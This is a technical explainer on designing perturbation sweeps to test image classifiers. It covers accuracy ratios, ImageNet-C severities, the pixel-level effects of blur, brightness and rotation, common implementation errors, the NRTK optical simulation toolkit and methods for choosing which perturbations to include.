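# Perturbation sweeps for testing image classifiers: choosing the types, ranges and step sizes

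## What is a perturbation sweep?

A perturbation sweep tests how accurately an image classifier labels altered or degraded images. The tester takes images whose correct labels are known, applies one artificial change to all of them, such as blur, extra brightness or rotation, and measures the classifier's accuracy at a series of strengths. This shows how accuracy changes as the alteration gets stronger. Sweeps are useful because research datasets tend to contain clean, well-lit photographs, and a single accuracy figure from those is poor evidence of how the classifier will perform when a camera is out of focus, tilted or used at dusk, or when its files are compressed.

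### Classifiers, accuracy and the parts of a sweep

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most research on this subject, has 1,000 classes, including Persian cat and toy poodle. The last stage of a classifier network is typically a softmax layer, as Dodge and Karam (2016) describe in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. This layer turns the network's raw scores into one number per class. The numbers sum to one, and people usually read each as the network's confidence in that class. Sorting them from highest to lowest gives a ranked list of guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct only if the first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy accepts a match anywhere in the first five, which is fairer when a photograph holds several objects and the label names only the dominant one. "Accuracy"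 alone usually means top-1.

The calculation itself is a plain count. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

Acc(C, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[C(x) = y]

where C is the classifier, D is the test set, and the sum runs over every image x and its label y. The term 1[C(x) = y] equals 1 when the classifier's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Confidence plays no part: a correct answer at 0.35 counts the same as one at 0.99. This matters for sweeps, because confidence can slide for some time before the top answer changes. In the sample images that Dodge and Karam examined closely, every network's confidence in the correct class fell as image quality fell.

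A perturbation is a function that takes an image and a number and returns a changed image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) writes this as x′ = T(x; c), where x is the original image, T is the type of change and c sets its strength. For example, c is an angle in degrees for rotation and a width in pixels for blur. Other authors call perturbations corruptions, distortions or transformations, but the formula covers all of them.

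A level is one value of c at which the tester runs the model. The range is the interval from the smallest value to the largest, and the step size is the distance between neighbouring levels. Plotting accuracy against c gives the response curve. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, adapted this kind of plot from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people respond to finely controlled stimuli. They argued that a curve can show the conditions under which a model starts to fail, which an average over a large dataset cannot. For example, a single average score for contrast would have hidden an asymmetry they found in five well-known networks. Accuracy dropped quickly when they raised the contrast of photographs, but when they lowered it, accuracy held until the objects had very little contrast left.

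### A small sweep, worked through

Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled images and wants to know how a classifier handles images from tilted cameras. The perturbation is rotation, the range is −30 to 30 degrees, and the step size is 10 degrees, which makes seven levels. The tester rotates all 1,000 images by −30 degrees, runs the classifier on them, and counts how many predictions match the original labels. The tester then repeats this at the other six levels, for a total of 7,000 predictions. The accuracies below are invented.

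| Rotation (degrees) | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 620 | 62% | 0.78 |
| −20 | 710 | 71% | 0.89 |
| −10 | 770 | 77% | 0.96 |
| 0 | 800 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 780 | 78% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 700 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 30 | 600 | 60% | 0.75 |

This imaginary model's clean accuracy, measured at 0 degrees, is 80%. Its accuracy falls by two or three percentage points at a tilt of 10 degrees and by about twenty at 30 degrees. The sweep doesn't measure accuracy at 15 degrees, but we can make a reasonable guess from the neighbouring levels.

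The last column is the accuracy ratio, which is the accuracy on perturbed images divided by the accuracy on clean ones. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) call it a robustness score in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*. A value near 1 means the perturbation reduced accuracy very little. Their standard network had a clean accuracy of 0.83 and a ratio of 0.81 under Gaussian noise (random grain added to every pixel), so it classified about 67% of the noisy images correctly.

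The ratio is convenient for comparing models with different clean accuracies, but it can mislead because it hides those differences. Suppose a second invented model has an accuracy of 50% on clean images and 45% at 30 degrees. Its ratio at that angle is 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the model in the table, but it gets 150 fewer images right. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) points out the extreme case of an untrained model that answers at random. Its accuracy is equally bad with and without the perturbation, so its ratio is 1. Printing clean accuracy beside the ratio, and comparing ratios only between models with similar clean accuracies, avoids this problem.

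One minus the ratio usually underestimates the share of originally correct images that the model misclassifies after the perturbation, because some images it first got wrong come out right after the change. At 30 degrees, the imaginary model has a net loss of 200 correct answers, which could be 230 lost and 30 gained. Zimmerli and colleagues checked an estimate of this form against the true share for 36 models and 19 kinds of image change, and found it too low by about three percentage points on average. An error of that size is tolerable for ranking models, but less acceptable for a claim about how many images a perturbation breaks.

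### Why the label has to survive

A sweep compares the classifier's answer for the changed image with the label of the original. This comparison only makes sense if the perturbation is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so the sweep would mark a classifier wrong for correctly answering "9". *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of a test, which applies only changes that should leave the true label as it was. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) similarly describes the perturbations of interest as those that change an image's appearance but not its semantic content.

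Whether a perturbation preserves the label often depends on its strength as much as on its type. A bird is still recognisable in light fog, but enough fog hides it completely. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a vision model's internal representations, omits the strongest of five standard levels because the degradation often obscures the object. A tester who includes such levels will see the response curve fall, but can't tell from the curve alone whether the model failed or the object was no longer recognisable.

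### Sweeps and adversarial attacks

Perturbation sweeps and adversarial attacks both feed altered images to a classifier, and "robustness" in the literature can mean performance on either, but they measure different things. In a sweep, the tester chooses the changes in advance, without reference to the model, from the kinds that cameras and weather produce, and reports average accuracy. In an adversarial attack, someone searches for a change that makes a specific model fail on a specific image.

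The best-known attacks work on individual pixels. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks Laugros and colleagues used, computes whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that increases it. The resulting image can look unchanged to a person. Dodge and Karam excluded such images from their study because noise chosen that carefully is unlikely to occur in practice, while blur and sensor noise are common.

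Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, formally distinguish robustness to common perturbations from adversarial robustness. The first is the expected accuracy over the perturbations that occur in the world, weighted by how often they occur. The second is the minimum accuracy, under the worst small change an attacker could find. A plain average over the seven levels in the table is 71%, but it weights every level equally, so it fits a camera that is tilted 30 degrees as often as it is level. For a camera that never tilts more than 10 degrees, the average of the three middle levels, about 78%, is a better estimate.

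A classifier's average accuracy across rotations can be much higher than its accuracy when an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly at every angle. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested a standard ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, on rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Accuracy was 75.96% on the original images and 67.90% at randomly chosen angles. It fell to 44.98% when they tried 31 angles per image, in steps of 2 degrees, and required the model to be right at all of them. A sweep with the same range and step size would produce the same images, so this test differs only in how it scores them.

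A response curve therefore gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. In the invented sweep that bound is 60%, the lowest point on the curve. Worst-case accuracy is exactly 60% if the images that fail at 30 degrees include all those that fail at other angles, and lower otherwise. It could even be zero, because the table's 2,020 errors are enough for each of the 1,000 images to fail at least once. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which real models misclassify a given image often form separate ranges, with correct answers in between. Measuring worst-case accuracy requires the result for each image at each level, not just the totals.

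Success in a perturbation sweep also doesn't reliably carry over to attacks, or the reverse. Laugros and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the two kinds of robustness are independent. In Engstrom and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network trained to resist pixel attacks had an accuracy ratio of 0.78 under random rotation, slightly below an ordinary network's 0.81. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against pixel attacks made predictions markedly more stable under ordinary noise, blur and weather effects, even though attackers had already broken it. It seems safest to treat a sweep as evidence only about the perturbations it includes and to test for attacks separately.

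### From image-quality studies to ImageNet-C

The method grew out of work on image quality. Dodge and Karam ran what they described as the first large-scale evaluation of deep networks on natural images under different types and levels of quality loss. They tested four networks that were standard at the time on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. They varied the width of a Gaussian blur from 1 to 9 in steps of 1, the standard deviation of added noise from 10 to 100 in steps of 10, the blend with a grey image (which lowers contrast) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the JPEG quality setting from 2 to 20 in steps of 2. The fifth perturbation was JPEG2000 compression. Blur and noise reduced accuracy by far the most, while compression had almost no effect until quality was very low. At a noise level of 90, the networks averaged under 20% accuracy on images that Dodge and Karam said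 people could still recognise easily.

Each study of this kind chose its own perturbations and strengths, which made results hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to fix that, and named moving goalposts and cherry-picked results among the problems they wanted to prevent. The benchmark has 15 main perturbations in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
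- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 perturbations comes at five severities, ranked from 1 to 5, which stand for parameter values the authors chose, so there are 75 perturbed versions of every photograph. Four extra perturbations, one per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), let researchers tune a model during development without fitting it to the 15 used for testing. Where possible, the authors also varied each perturbation within a severity, so that no two images have the same fog. The results are combined into one summary score, measured relative to an older network. Laugros and colleagues objected that the selection contains three noises and four blurs but no rotation, translation or occlusion.

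ImageNet-C is seven years old, and its format is still in use. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) credits it with setting the pattern of five severities per perturbation, which later benchmarks carried over to object detection. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C and also applies the same 15 perturbation types to ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs. Arif and colleagues keep the five severities and add a zero for "no change". Some newer work departs from the pattern. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, has 42 perturbations at three severities each, plus seven that are either on or off.

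A paper can use the five-level format but run only part of the sweep. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a study of models that adapt during testing, reports only severity 5 and calls this standard practice. *SwordBench* discards that level as too degraded to classify. One level gives a single point on the response curve, so it cannot show where the decline begins. Even all five levels are of limited use for testing a particular camera, because "severity 3" is a rank, not a blur width that an engineer could compare with a lens. The fixed format is useful for comparing published models, but a tester with a question about one deployment generally needs levels in the parameter's own unit.

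### What the designer has to decide

Designing a perturbation sweep means choosing which types of perturbation to apply, over what range, in what steps, and with how many images at each level. The types determine which weaknesses the sweep can detect. Too narrow a range may produce a flat, uninformative curve, and too wide a range wastes effort on images whose labels no longer hold. Coarse steps can miss the point where accuracy starts to fall. With too few images, the accuracy measured at each level depends heavily on chance. These choices also determine how much computation the sweep needs, because the numbers of types, levels and images per level multiply together.

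| Sweep | Types | Levels per type | Images per level | Predictions per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation example | 1 | 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Dodge and Karam | 5 | 9 to 11 | 10,000 | 510,000 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 5 | 50,000 | 3,750,000 |

Halving the step size in the rotation example would give 13 levels and 13,000 predictions. With the same number of predictions, the tester could instead keep the seven levels and run about 1,850 images at each, which would make the curve less noisy but leave the same gaps between levels.

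## What do the settings for blur, brightness and rotation change in an image?

A tester needs to know what a parameter does to the pixels before choosing its range or step size. Blur, brightness and rotation each have their own unit and their own value for "no change". Each is also prone to implementation errors that lower accuracy themselves or hide a drop caused by the condition being tested.

### Blur

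Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The grid of weights is the kernel. Gaussian blur takes its weights from a bell curve:

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / (2σ²)) / (2πσ²)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances to a neighbouring pixel, and σ (sigma) is the width of the curve in pixels. Along one axis with σ = 1, a pixel keeps about 40% of its own value and takes 24% from each immediate neighbour and 5% from each pixel one step further out. The "no change" setting is σ = 0, but the formula would then divide by zero, so the code has to skip the blur at that level.

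Software cuts the kernel off at a finite size. If that size stays fixed while σ grows, the blur levels off. For example, a kernel 3 pixels wide with a nominal σ of 5 has nearly equal weights and an actual spread of about 0.8 pixels. The response curve then flattens, and the model appears to withstand a stronger blur than was actually applied. A kernel that extends at least 3σ to each side avoids this.

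Defocus and motion blur need different kernels from Gaussian blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, so a common defocus kernel has equal weights inside a circle of radius r. Motion blur averages pixels along a line of length L at a chosen angle. The image is unchanged at r = 0 for the disc and at L = 1 for the line, which is then a single pixel. The parameters σ, r and L are all in pixels, but equal values don't produce equal blur. To match the spread of a Gaussian with σ = 2, a disc needs a radius of about 4 and a line needs a length of 7, though the line blurs in only one direction.

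The effect of a given σ also depends on the size of the image. Gaussian blur multiplies the contrast of a striped pattern by exp(−2π²σ²/P²), where P is the width in pixels of one repeat of the pattern. If a row of railings repeats eight times across the image, a blur of σ = 2 leaves 90% of its contrast in an image 224 pixels wide, where P is 28, but less than 1% in an image 32 pixels wide, where P is 4. The larger image would need σ = 14 to lose as much contrast. Testers can compare blur settings across datasets by dividing σ by the image width.

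The effect of a blur setting also depends on whether the blur comes before or after resizing. Many classifiers take a 224-pixel input, so the loading code shrinks larger photographs first. If the tester blurs an 896-pixel photograph with σ = 2 and then shrinks it to 224 pixels, σ shrinks too, to about 0.5. For a 448-pixel photograph it would shrink to about 1, so in a dataset of mixed sizes the same setting produces different amounts of blur. Blurring after resizing gives every image the same σ at the network's input. Blurring before resizing is closer to what a camera does, because the lens blurs the image before any software resizes it. The report of a sweep should state the image size at which σ applies.

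Successive Gaussian blurs combine as the square root of the summed squares:

σ_total = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Gaussian blurs combine by adding the squares of their widths (σ), so blurs of 3 and 4 pixels make a blur of 5 pixels, not 7. If a photograph already has a lens blur of about 1.5 pixels, adding σ = 0.5 brings the total only to 1.58, so the first few levels of a finely spaced sweep may change almost nothing. A common scripting error is to blur the output of the previous level instead of the original image. Levels labelled 1, 2 and 3 then have actual blurs of 1, 2.2 and 3.7 pixels.

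### Brightness

"Brightness" can mean at least four operations. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. The table shows what each operation does to an orange pixel with the values (200, 120, 40).

| Operation | Formula | No change | Example setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | v′ = v + b | b = 0 | b = 80 | (255, 200, 120) |
| Multiply | v′ = a · v | a = 1 | a = 1.4 | (255, 168, 56) |
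| Add to the HSV value channel | V′ = V + b | b = 0 | b = 80 | (255, 153, 51) |
| Gamma | v′ = 255 · (v/255)^γ | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | (226, 175, 101) |

The constant b is in grey levels, while a and γ have no unit. HSV describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value (V), where V is the largest of the red, green and blue values. In the first three rows, the red value should have become 280, but the software clips it to 255, the largest value the format can hold.

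Adding a constant raises all three values equally, which makes the orange paler. Multiplying keeps their proportions until one of them clips, and the colour then drifts towards yellow. The HSV version clips V before converting back to red, green and blue, so it preserves the hue. Gamma leaves 0 and 255 unchanged and moves the values in between, so it never clips. Some programs use 1/γ as the exponent, so a setting that brightens the image in one program can darken it in another.

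Clipping destroys detail. Adding 80 turns every value from 175 upwards into 255, so a cloud with values between 180 and 250 becomes a flat white patch, and subtracting 80 afterwards can't bring the detail back. Leaving out the clipping can be worse, because 8-bit values wrap round after 255, so 280 becomes 24 and bright parts of the image turn dark.

The scale of the pixel values is another source of error. Some libraries store pixels from 0 to 1, where adding 80 makes the whole image white. Classifiers usually normalise their input too. For example, the pipeline in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) clips the image to the range 0 to 1, subtracts an average for each colour (0.485 for red) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229 for red). If a tester adds the brightness after that step and then clips to 0–1, every pixel darker than average ends up at the same value. Such errors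 can affect the results more than the perturbation does. *ML-EXray* (2021), a study of faults in models deployed on phones and other small devices, found that normalising to the wrong scale could lower accuracy by up to 20%.

A brightness factor of 1 leaves an image unchanged, while lower factors darken it and higher factors brighten it. Multiplying pixel values by 2 turns every value of 128 or more white. Multiplying by 0.1 clips nothing, but rounding leaves only about 26 of the 256 grey levels. There is no reason to expect a classifier to tolerate both changes equally, so the range needs separate limits for darkening and brightening. A range of 0.5 to 1.5 is not balanced, because it takes a factor of 2 to undo a factor of 0.5.

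The same setting can also help one image and harm another. If the tester adds 60 to every pixel value, an underexposed photograph with values from 10 to 70 moves to 70–130, which is close to the averages in the normalisation step above. A bright photograph with values from 150 to 250 loses all detail above 195. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on 500 dark images and fell from 90% to 80% on 500 bright ones, overall accuracy would stay at 75% and the response curve would show no change. Grouping the test images by original average brightness and drawing a curve for each group would reveal both effects.

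None of the four formulas models exposure accurately. checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, a guide to a robustness toolkit, describes a factor of 0.5 as halving an image's brightness. This is true of the stored numbers, but most image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, where half the number corresponds to only about a fifth of the light. To simulate half the exposure, a tester has to convert the image to linear light, halve the values and convert back.

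### Rotation

Rotating an image by an angle θ moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

Rotation is set in degrees, and 0 leaves the image unchanged. The sine and cosine functions in many programming languages take radians, so a script that passes them 10 for a 10-degree rotation turns the image by the equivalent of 213 degrees. The direction also needs checking, because image coordinates usually count down from the top, which reverses the direction of a positive angle.

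Rotated pixels rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so the software has to interpolate. It usually finds where each output pixel came from and takes a weighted average of the four nearest source pixels, which is called bilinear interpolation. For an output pixel that came from column 10.3 and row 20.6, the four weights are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18.

Interpolating a rotated image averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs it slightly. Over all possible positions between pixels, this blur has the same spread as a Gaussian with σ of about 0.4 pixels. It appears even at small angles, because a turn of 1 degree moves the edge of a 224-pixel image by about 2 pixels, and pixels nearer the centre move by smaller, mostly fractional amounts. An image at 0 degrees is not interpolated or blurred, so blur alone may cause part of the drop in accuracy between 0 and the first rotated level. The effect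 is probably small on a 224-pixel image, but on a 32-pixel image it is proportionally as strong as σ = 2.9 would be at 224 pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation takes less compute and avoids the averaging, but it produces jagged edges and can return the original image unchanged at very small angles.

Rotating an image by θ and then by −θ isolates the effect of interpolation, because the object returns to its original orientation and any remaining difference is an artefact. *Improving digital signal interpolation* (2011) used reversible transformations like this to compare interpolation kernels on a 257-pixel pattern of radiating lines. The rotation angle was about 16.3 degrees, chosen because its sine and cosine are exactly 7/25 and 24/25, which avoids additional rounding errors.

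The larger problem is that when a square image rotates inside a fixed frame of the same size, its corners leave the frame and the frame's corners become empty. At 45 degrees, the overlap is a regular octagon. If the side of the square is 1, each empty corner is a triangle with two sides of 1 − √2/2 ≈ 0.293 and an area of about 0.043, so the four corners leave about 17% of the frame blank. For any angle θ from 0 to 90 degrees, the blank share is 1 − 2/(1 + sin θ + cos θ).

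| Rotation (degrees) | Blank share of the frame |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 20 | 12.3% |
| 30 | 15.5% |
| 45 | 17.2% |

Rotating an image leaves blank corners, which grow fastest at small angles, where a tester would most like to attribute any loss of accuracy to the tilt. The software fills these corners, usually with black, and the classifier may respond to the fill. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a network with black corners and tested it with corners filled by mirrored image content, or the reverse. The rotation cannot explain that drop, because the object was equally tilted in both cases.

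Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from content lost at the edges. They trained networks on images placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame. A standard network classified 23.81% of ImageNet photographs correctly at every tested angle with the canvas, compared with 44.98% without it. They concluded that cropping doesn't account for the errors, and the figures support that. However, the test doesn't rule out the black fill as a cause, because the padded images contain even more black, and its outline turns with the angle. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reported results only for images without the canvas, on the grounds that the two versions gave similar results. A tester shouldn't assume this for a new dataset, because the two versions gave very different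 results on ImageNet in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

A circular mask makes the border identical at every angle. *TSS* (2020), a method for proving that a classifier resists image transformations, rotates the image and then blackens every pixel further from the centre than half the shorter side. This removes 21.5% of the area of a square image. For a fair sweep, the tester also has to mask the unrotated images and measure clean accuracy on those. Otherwise the curve has a step at 0 degrees caused by the mask. Masking may lower clean accuracy, particularly when objects extend into the corners.

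If the source photographs are large enough, it is better to rotate first and crop afterwards, so that real surroundings fill the corners. A 224-pixel square at 45 degrees needs a source at least 317 pixels across. The crop must be the same size at every level, because cropping each image to the largest rectangle that fits would zoom in more at larger angles. If neither option is practical, the tester can paste the empty corners for each angle onto unrotated images and measure how much the corners alone reduce performance. Rotating a plain white image with black fill shows which pixels belong to the corners. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) built its masks this way.

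Even a clean crop can carry traces of the rotation. JPEG files compress an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which leave a faint grid that rotates with the photograph. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate the angle of rotated and cropped photographs. One network relied largely on the grid, and its average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees when he saved the test images as JPEGs again, which added a new, upright grid. Networks that predicted the angle as a continuous quantity barely used the grid, and the study gives no evidence that ordinary object classifiers use it. Saving the images again at the same JPEG quality for every rotation level, including 0 degrees, is still a simple precaution. It gives every image an upright grid, as in a photograph from a tilted camera.

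### The same parameter name in different libraries

The same parameter name can refer to different operations. "Blur 5" may mean a σ of 5 pixels in one library and a kernel 5 pixels wide in another, where σ is nearer 1. A "limit" is often the end of a range from which a value is drawn at random. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*, a maximum translation limit of 100 shifts the image by a random amount between 0 and 100 pixels, whereas the rotation example sets both ends of its range to 45 to get exactly 45 degrees. A sweep needs fixed values like the 45 degrees, because levels drawn from random ranges would overlap.

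Different libraries can produce different images from the same operation and setting. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) compared resizing in the image libraries Pillow and OpenCV and found that methods with the same name gave different results, partly because the libraries round differently. When shrinking an image, Pillow widens its interpolation kernel to suppress jagged patterns, while scikit-image applies a Gaussian blur first, as *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* describes. The library may therefore have already blurred an image that the tester treats as unblurred. Libraries also differ in how they open image files. According to *SysNoise* (2023), some decode JPEGs with a faster, less exact calculation, and accuracy drops when the decoder differs from the one used in training.

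These effects are usually modest. *ML-EXray* found that changing the resizing function moved top-1 accuracy by 1 to 3%. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* found that different resizing paths changed some top-1 predictions, but random noise of the same overall size often changed at least as many. But a difference of 2 points is as large as the loss at 10 degrees in the invented rotation sweep, so testing two models with different libraries could reverse a close comparison.

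A few checks catch most of these errors. The tester can run the no-change setting through the full pipeline and confirm that accuracy matches the known clean figure. The tester can also measure the kernel's real width by blurring a black image with one white dot in the middle. The record of the sweep should list the levels, the library and its version, and the interpolation and fill methods.

### Simulating optics and sensors with NRTK

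Engineers often know the physical cause of image damage, such as how much a mast vibrates or which lens the camera has, rather than the pixel formula that describes the result. The open-source Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which reached version 1.0 in April 2026, generates perturbations from such physical descriptions. According to *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the NRTK documentation, standard augmentation libraries offer rotation, scaling and noise but leave out the physics of particular sensors. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test framework for camera-based navigation, similarly argues for real-world units, such as fog visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour, because results in those units correspond to operating conditions.

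NRTK's optical perturbations use the pyBSM library. pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* describes how the library simulates light travelling from the scene through the atmosphere and the lens to the sensor. Each source of blur has a point-spread function, the smear that a single point of light would leave on the sensor. The Gaussian kernel above is a simple example. The software combines the smears from turbulence, vibration, diffraction, defocus and the pixels themselves, then applies the result to the image. The inputs include the focal length and pixel spacing in metres, the exposure time in seconds and the vibration in radians.

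To convert an angle into pixels, the tester divides it by the angle that one pixel covers, which is approximately the pixel spacing divided by the focal length. The code in NRTK's *Apply Optical Perturbations* sets a vibration of 0.0002 radians. On a sensor with pixels 3.76 micrometres apart, that is a blur of about 1.9 pixels behind a 35 mm lens and 10.6 pixels behind a 200 mm lens. A sweep in radians therefore shows that the same vibration blurs the image far more through a longer lens, which a sweep in pixels would miss. The conversion also requires correct camera data. pyBSM's example camera has a 200 mm lens, but the list of settings gives its focal length as 0.035 metres (35 mm). A tester who copied that figure would underestimate the vibration blur by a factor of more than five.

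Defocus has a more serious problem with units. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Visual Focus Perturbations*, written for an earlier version, the width of the blur spot is an angle, and a blur of about 5 pixels is 5 times the pixel size divided by the focal length. The newer *Target Out of Focus Simulation Module* gives the same parameter in metres. pyBSM's underlying formula takes spatial frequencies per radian, so the width has to be an angle for the units to cancel. The example values don't settle the unit either, since the newer page uses 0.000005 in its code and 0.0002 for "light" blur, while *Apply Optical Perturbations* uses 0.5 with no unit. The width is also a 1/e radius, the distance at which the blur spot has faded to 37% of its peak, which for a Gaussian is 1.41 times σ. The function is undefined at 0, so the no-change level needs the original image or a negligible width. The white-dot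 check is especially worthwhile for defocus.

The defocus function is a Gaussian approximation that pyBSM keeps for backward compatibility, alongside an exact version that takes the wavelength, aperture, focal length and focus error. NRTK's module blurs the whole image equally, whereas a real lens can produce a sharp foreground and a blurred background. Brightness in NRTK is still a multiplying factor and rotation still fills the corners with a chosen colour, so the earlier cautions about both apply.

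The simulation also needs details of how the original image was taken. When the camera is unknown, NRTK can estimate its settings. NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* starts its estimate for a drone photograph by assuming that the people in it are 1.7 metres tall and on average 58 pixels high, which gives a scale of about 3 centimetres per pixel. An error in this scale causes an error in the simulated blur. The software can only degrade an image, so the original must be at least as sharp as the best condition in the sweep.

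Physical units make the levels easier to interpret, but they don't guarantee that the images are realistic. As of February 2026, NRTK's *Validation and Trust* listed the code's correctness as verified and the comparison with real degraded photographs as still in progress. It calls the perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative" and warns against using them for certification or for precise predictions of real-world performance. A tester with access to the actual camera could check the simulated images against a few deliberately defocused photographs.

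## Which perturbations should a test include?

Image libraries offer many more perturbations than most tests need. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, found 50 in two sources, the Albumentations library and ImageNet-C. A tester who ran all 50 would have to interpret 50 response curves, many of them for conditions that the camera will never encounter. Any average over the curves would also depend on how many near-duplicates the list contains. Testers can narrow the list by working out what could go wrong in use, by measuring which perturbations lower a model's accuracy, or by tracing where in the camera system each one arises. These methods can produce different lists. For example, JPEG compression is included when testers select by hazard but excluded when they select by measured accuracy.

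### Starting from hazards

Hu and colleagues wanted perturbations that correspond to real dangers, so they used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. HAZOP stands for "hazard and operability study", a method from the chemical industry in which engineers take each property of a process, such as pressure, and consider what would happen if there were more, less or none of it. CV-HAZOP applies this method to the light sources, the medium the light travels through, the object, the observer (usually a camera) and the algorithm. Each entry combines one of these locations with a property and a guide word for how the property changes. Defocus blur, for example, corresponds to entry 1018, a change in the observer's focus.

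Of the checklist's 1,470 entries, 954 were kept because a change to a single image can represent them. Entries about the algorithm were removed because they describe changes to the software rather than the image. Entries about the number of observers were removed because they describe how several cameras interact, and entries about time were removed because altering one image can't show a change over time. These exclusions make sense for a perturbation sweep, but the hazards still exist, so a robot with two cameras needs a separate test for what happens when the cameras disagree.

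The authors then compared the 50 library perturbations with the remaining entries. They counted a perturbation as safety-related if they could identify the location it affects, the property it changes and how it changes that property. Forty-five perturbations met this criterion.

Of those, 31 could produce a continuous range of images. This filter is needed because a sweep must have a parameter to vary, and an image, for instance, is either mirrored or not. On-off perturbations can still cause errors, so if one occurs in practice, the tester should run it once and report the accuracy next to the curves.

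The last filter made the largest cut, from 31 perturbations to eight. Several perturbations can correspond to the same checklist entry, and the authors kept one for each entry: RGB changes, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. They later ran experiments on these eight with about 2,000 people, which may explain why they wanted a short list. Keeping one perturbation per entry shortens the list, but it assumes that perturbations for the same entry affect a model in similar ways, which the filter doesn't check.

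None of the eight perturbations moves or rotates the object, although a tilted camera is an obvious hazard. One likely reason is that the image-quality metric used to measure visual change suits perturbations that weaken the signal locally or add noise, and rotation does neither. A tester who copies the list would therefore also leave out movement and rotation, an omission that probably comes from the choice of metric.

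A checklist lets a safety assessor trace every included perturbation back to a physical event. However, the selection doesn't account for how likely each event is at a particular site. For example, frost is one of the final eight, but it is irrelevant to a camera in a heated warehouse.

### Keeping the perturbations that lower accuracy

Laugros and colleagues (2019) set three criteria for a good selection: completeness, virulence and non-overlapping. Completeness means covering most of the perturbations common in real applications. They collected 17 candidates from video surveillance, production lines, autonomous driving and earlier research, and gave a cause for each. For example, Gaussian noise can come from a hot sensor or poor lighting, and salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) can come from errors in converting an analogue signal to a digital one.

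Virulence means that the perturbation significantly lowers accuracy. The authors tested the candidates on one standard network and dropped quantization (rounding pixel values to fewer levels) and JPEG compression because their accuracy ratios were above 0.97. They argued that robustness to a harmless perturbation isn't an interesting property. They kept obstruction, which covers part of the image with a square, although its ratio was only slightly lower, at 0.95.

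These ratios depend on the range of strengths tested. Dodge and Karam's networks also lost little accuracy under compression until the quality was very low, so a ratio of 0.97 can't show that JPEG is harmless at every setting. In the 2019 study, the standard network has a ratio of 0.61 for defocus blur in one comparison and 0.78 for blur in another. A different range of blur widths could explain the gap.

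The ratios also depend on the model, which is a more serious objection. Laugros and colleagues tested four other networks, trained to resist pixel attacks, on the ten perturbations in their final list. The standard network had a ratio of 0.87 under contrast loss, while the other four had ratios between 0.73 and 0.78. Under brightness changes, the standard network had a ratio of 0.94 and the others 0.86 to 0.88. A tester who used only the standard network and dropped every perturbation with a ratio above 0.9 would have removed brightness, which reduced the other networks' accuracy by 12 to 14%. The study doesn't include the same comparison for JPEG or quantization, so those two might also have reduced the accuracy of some of the other networks.

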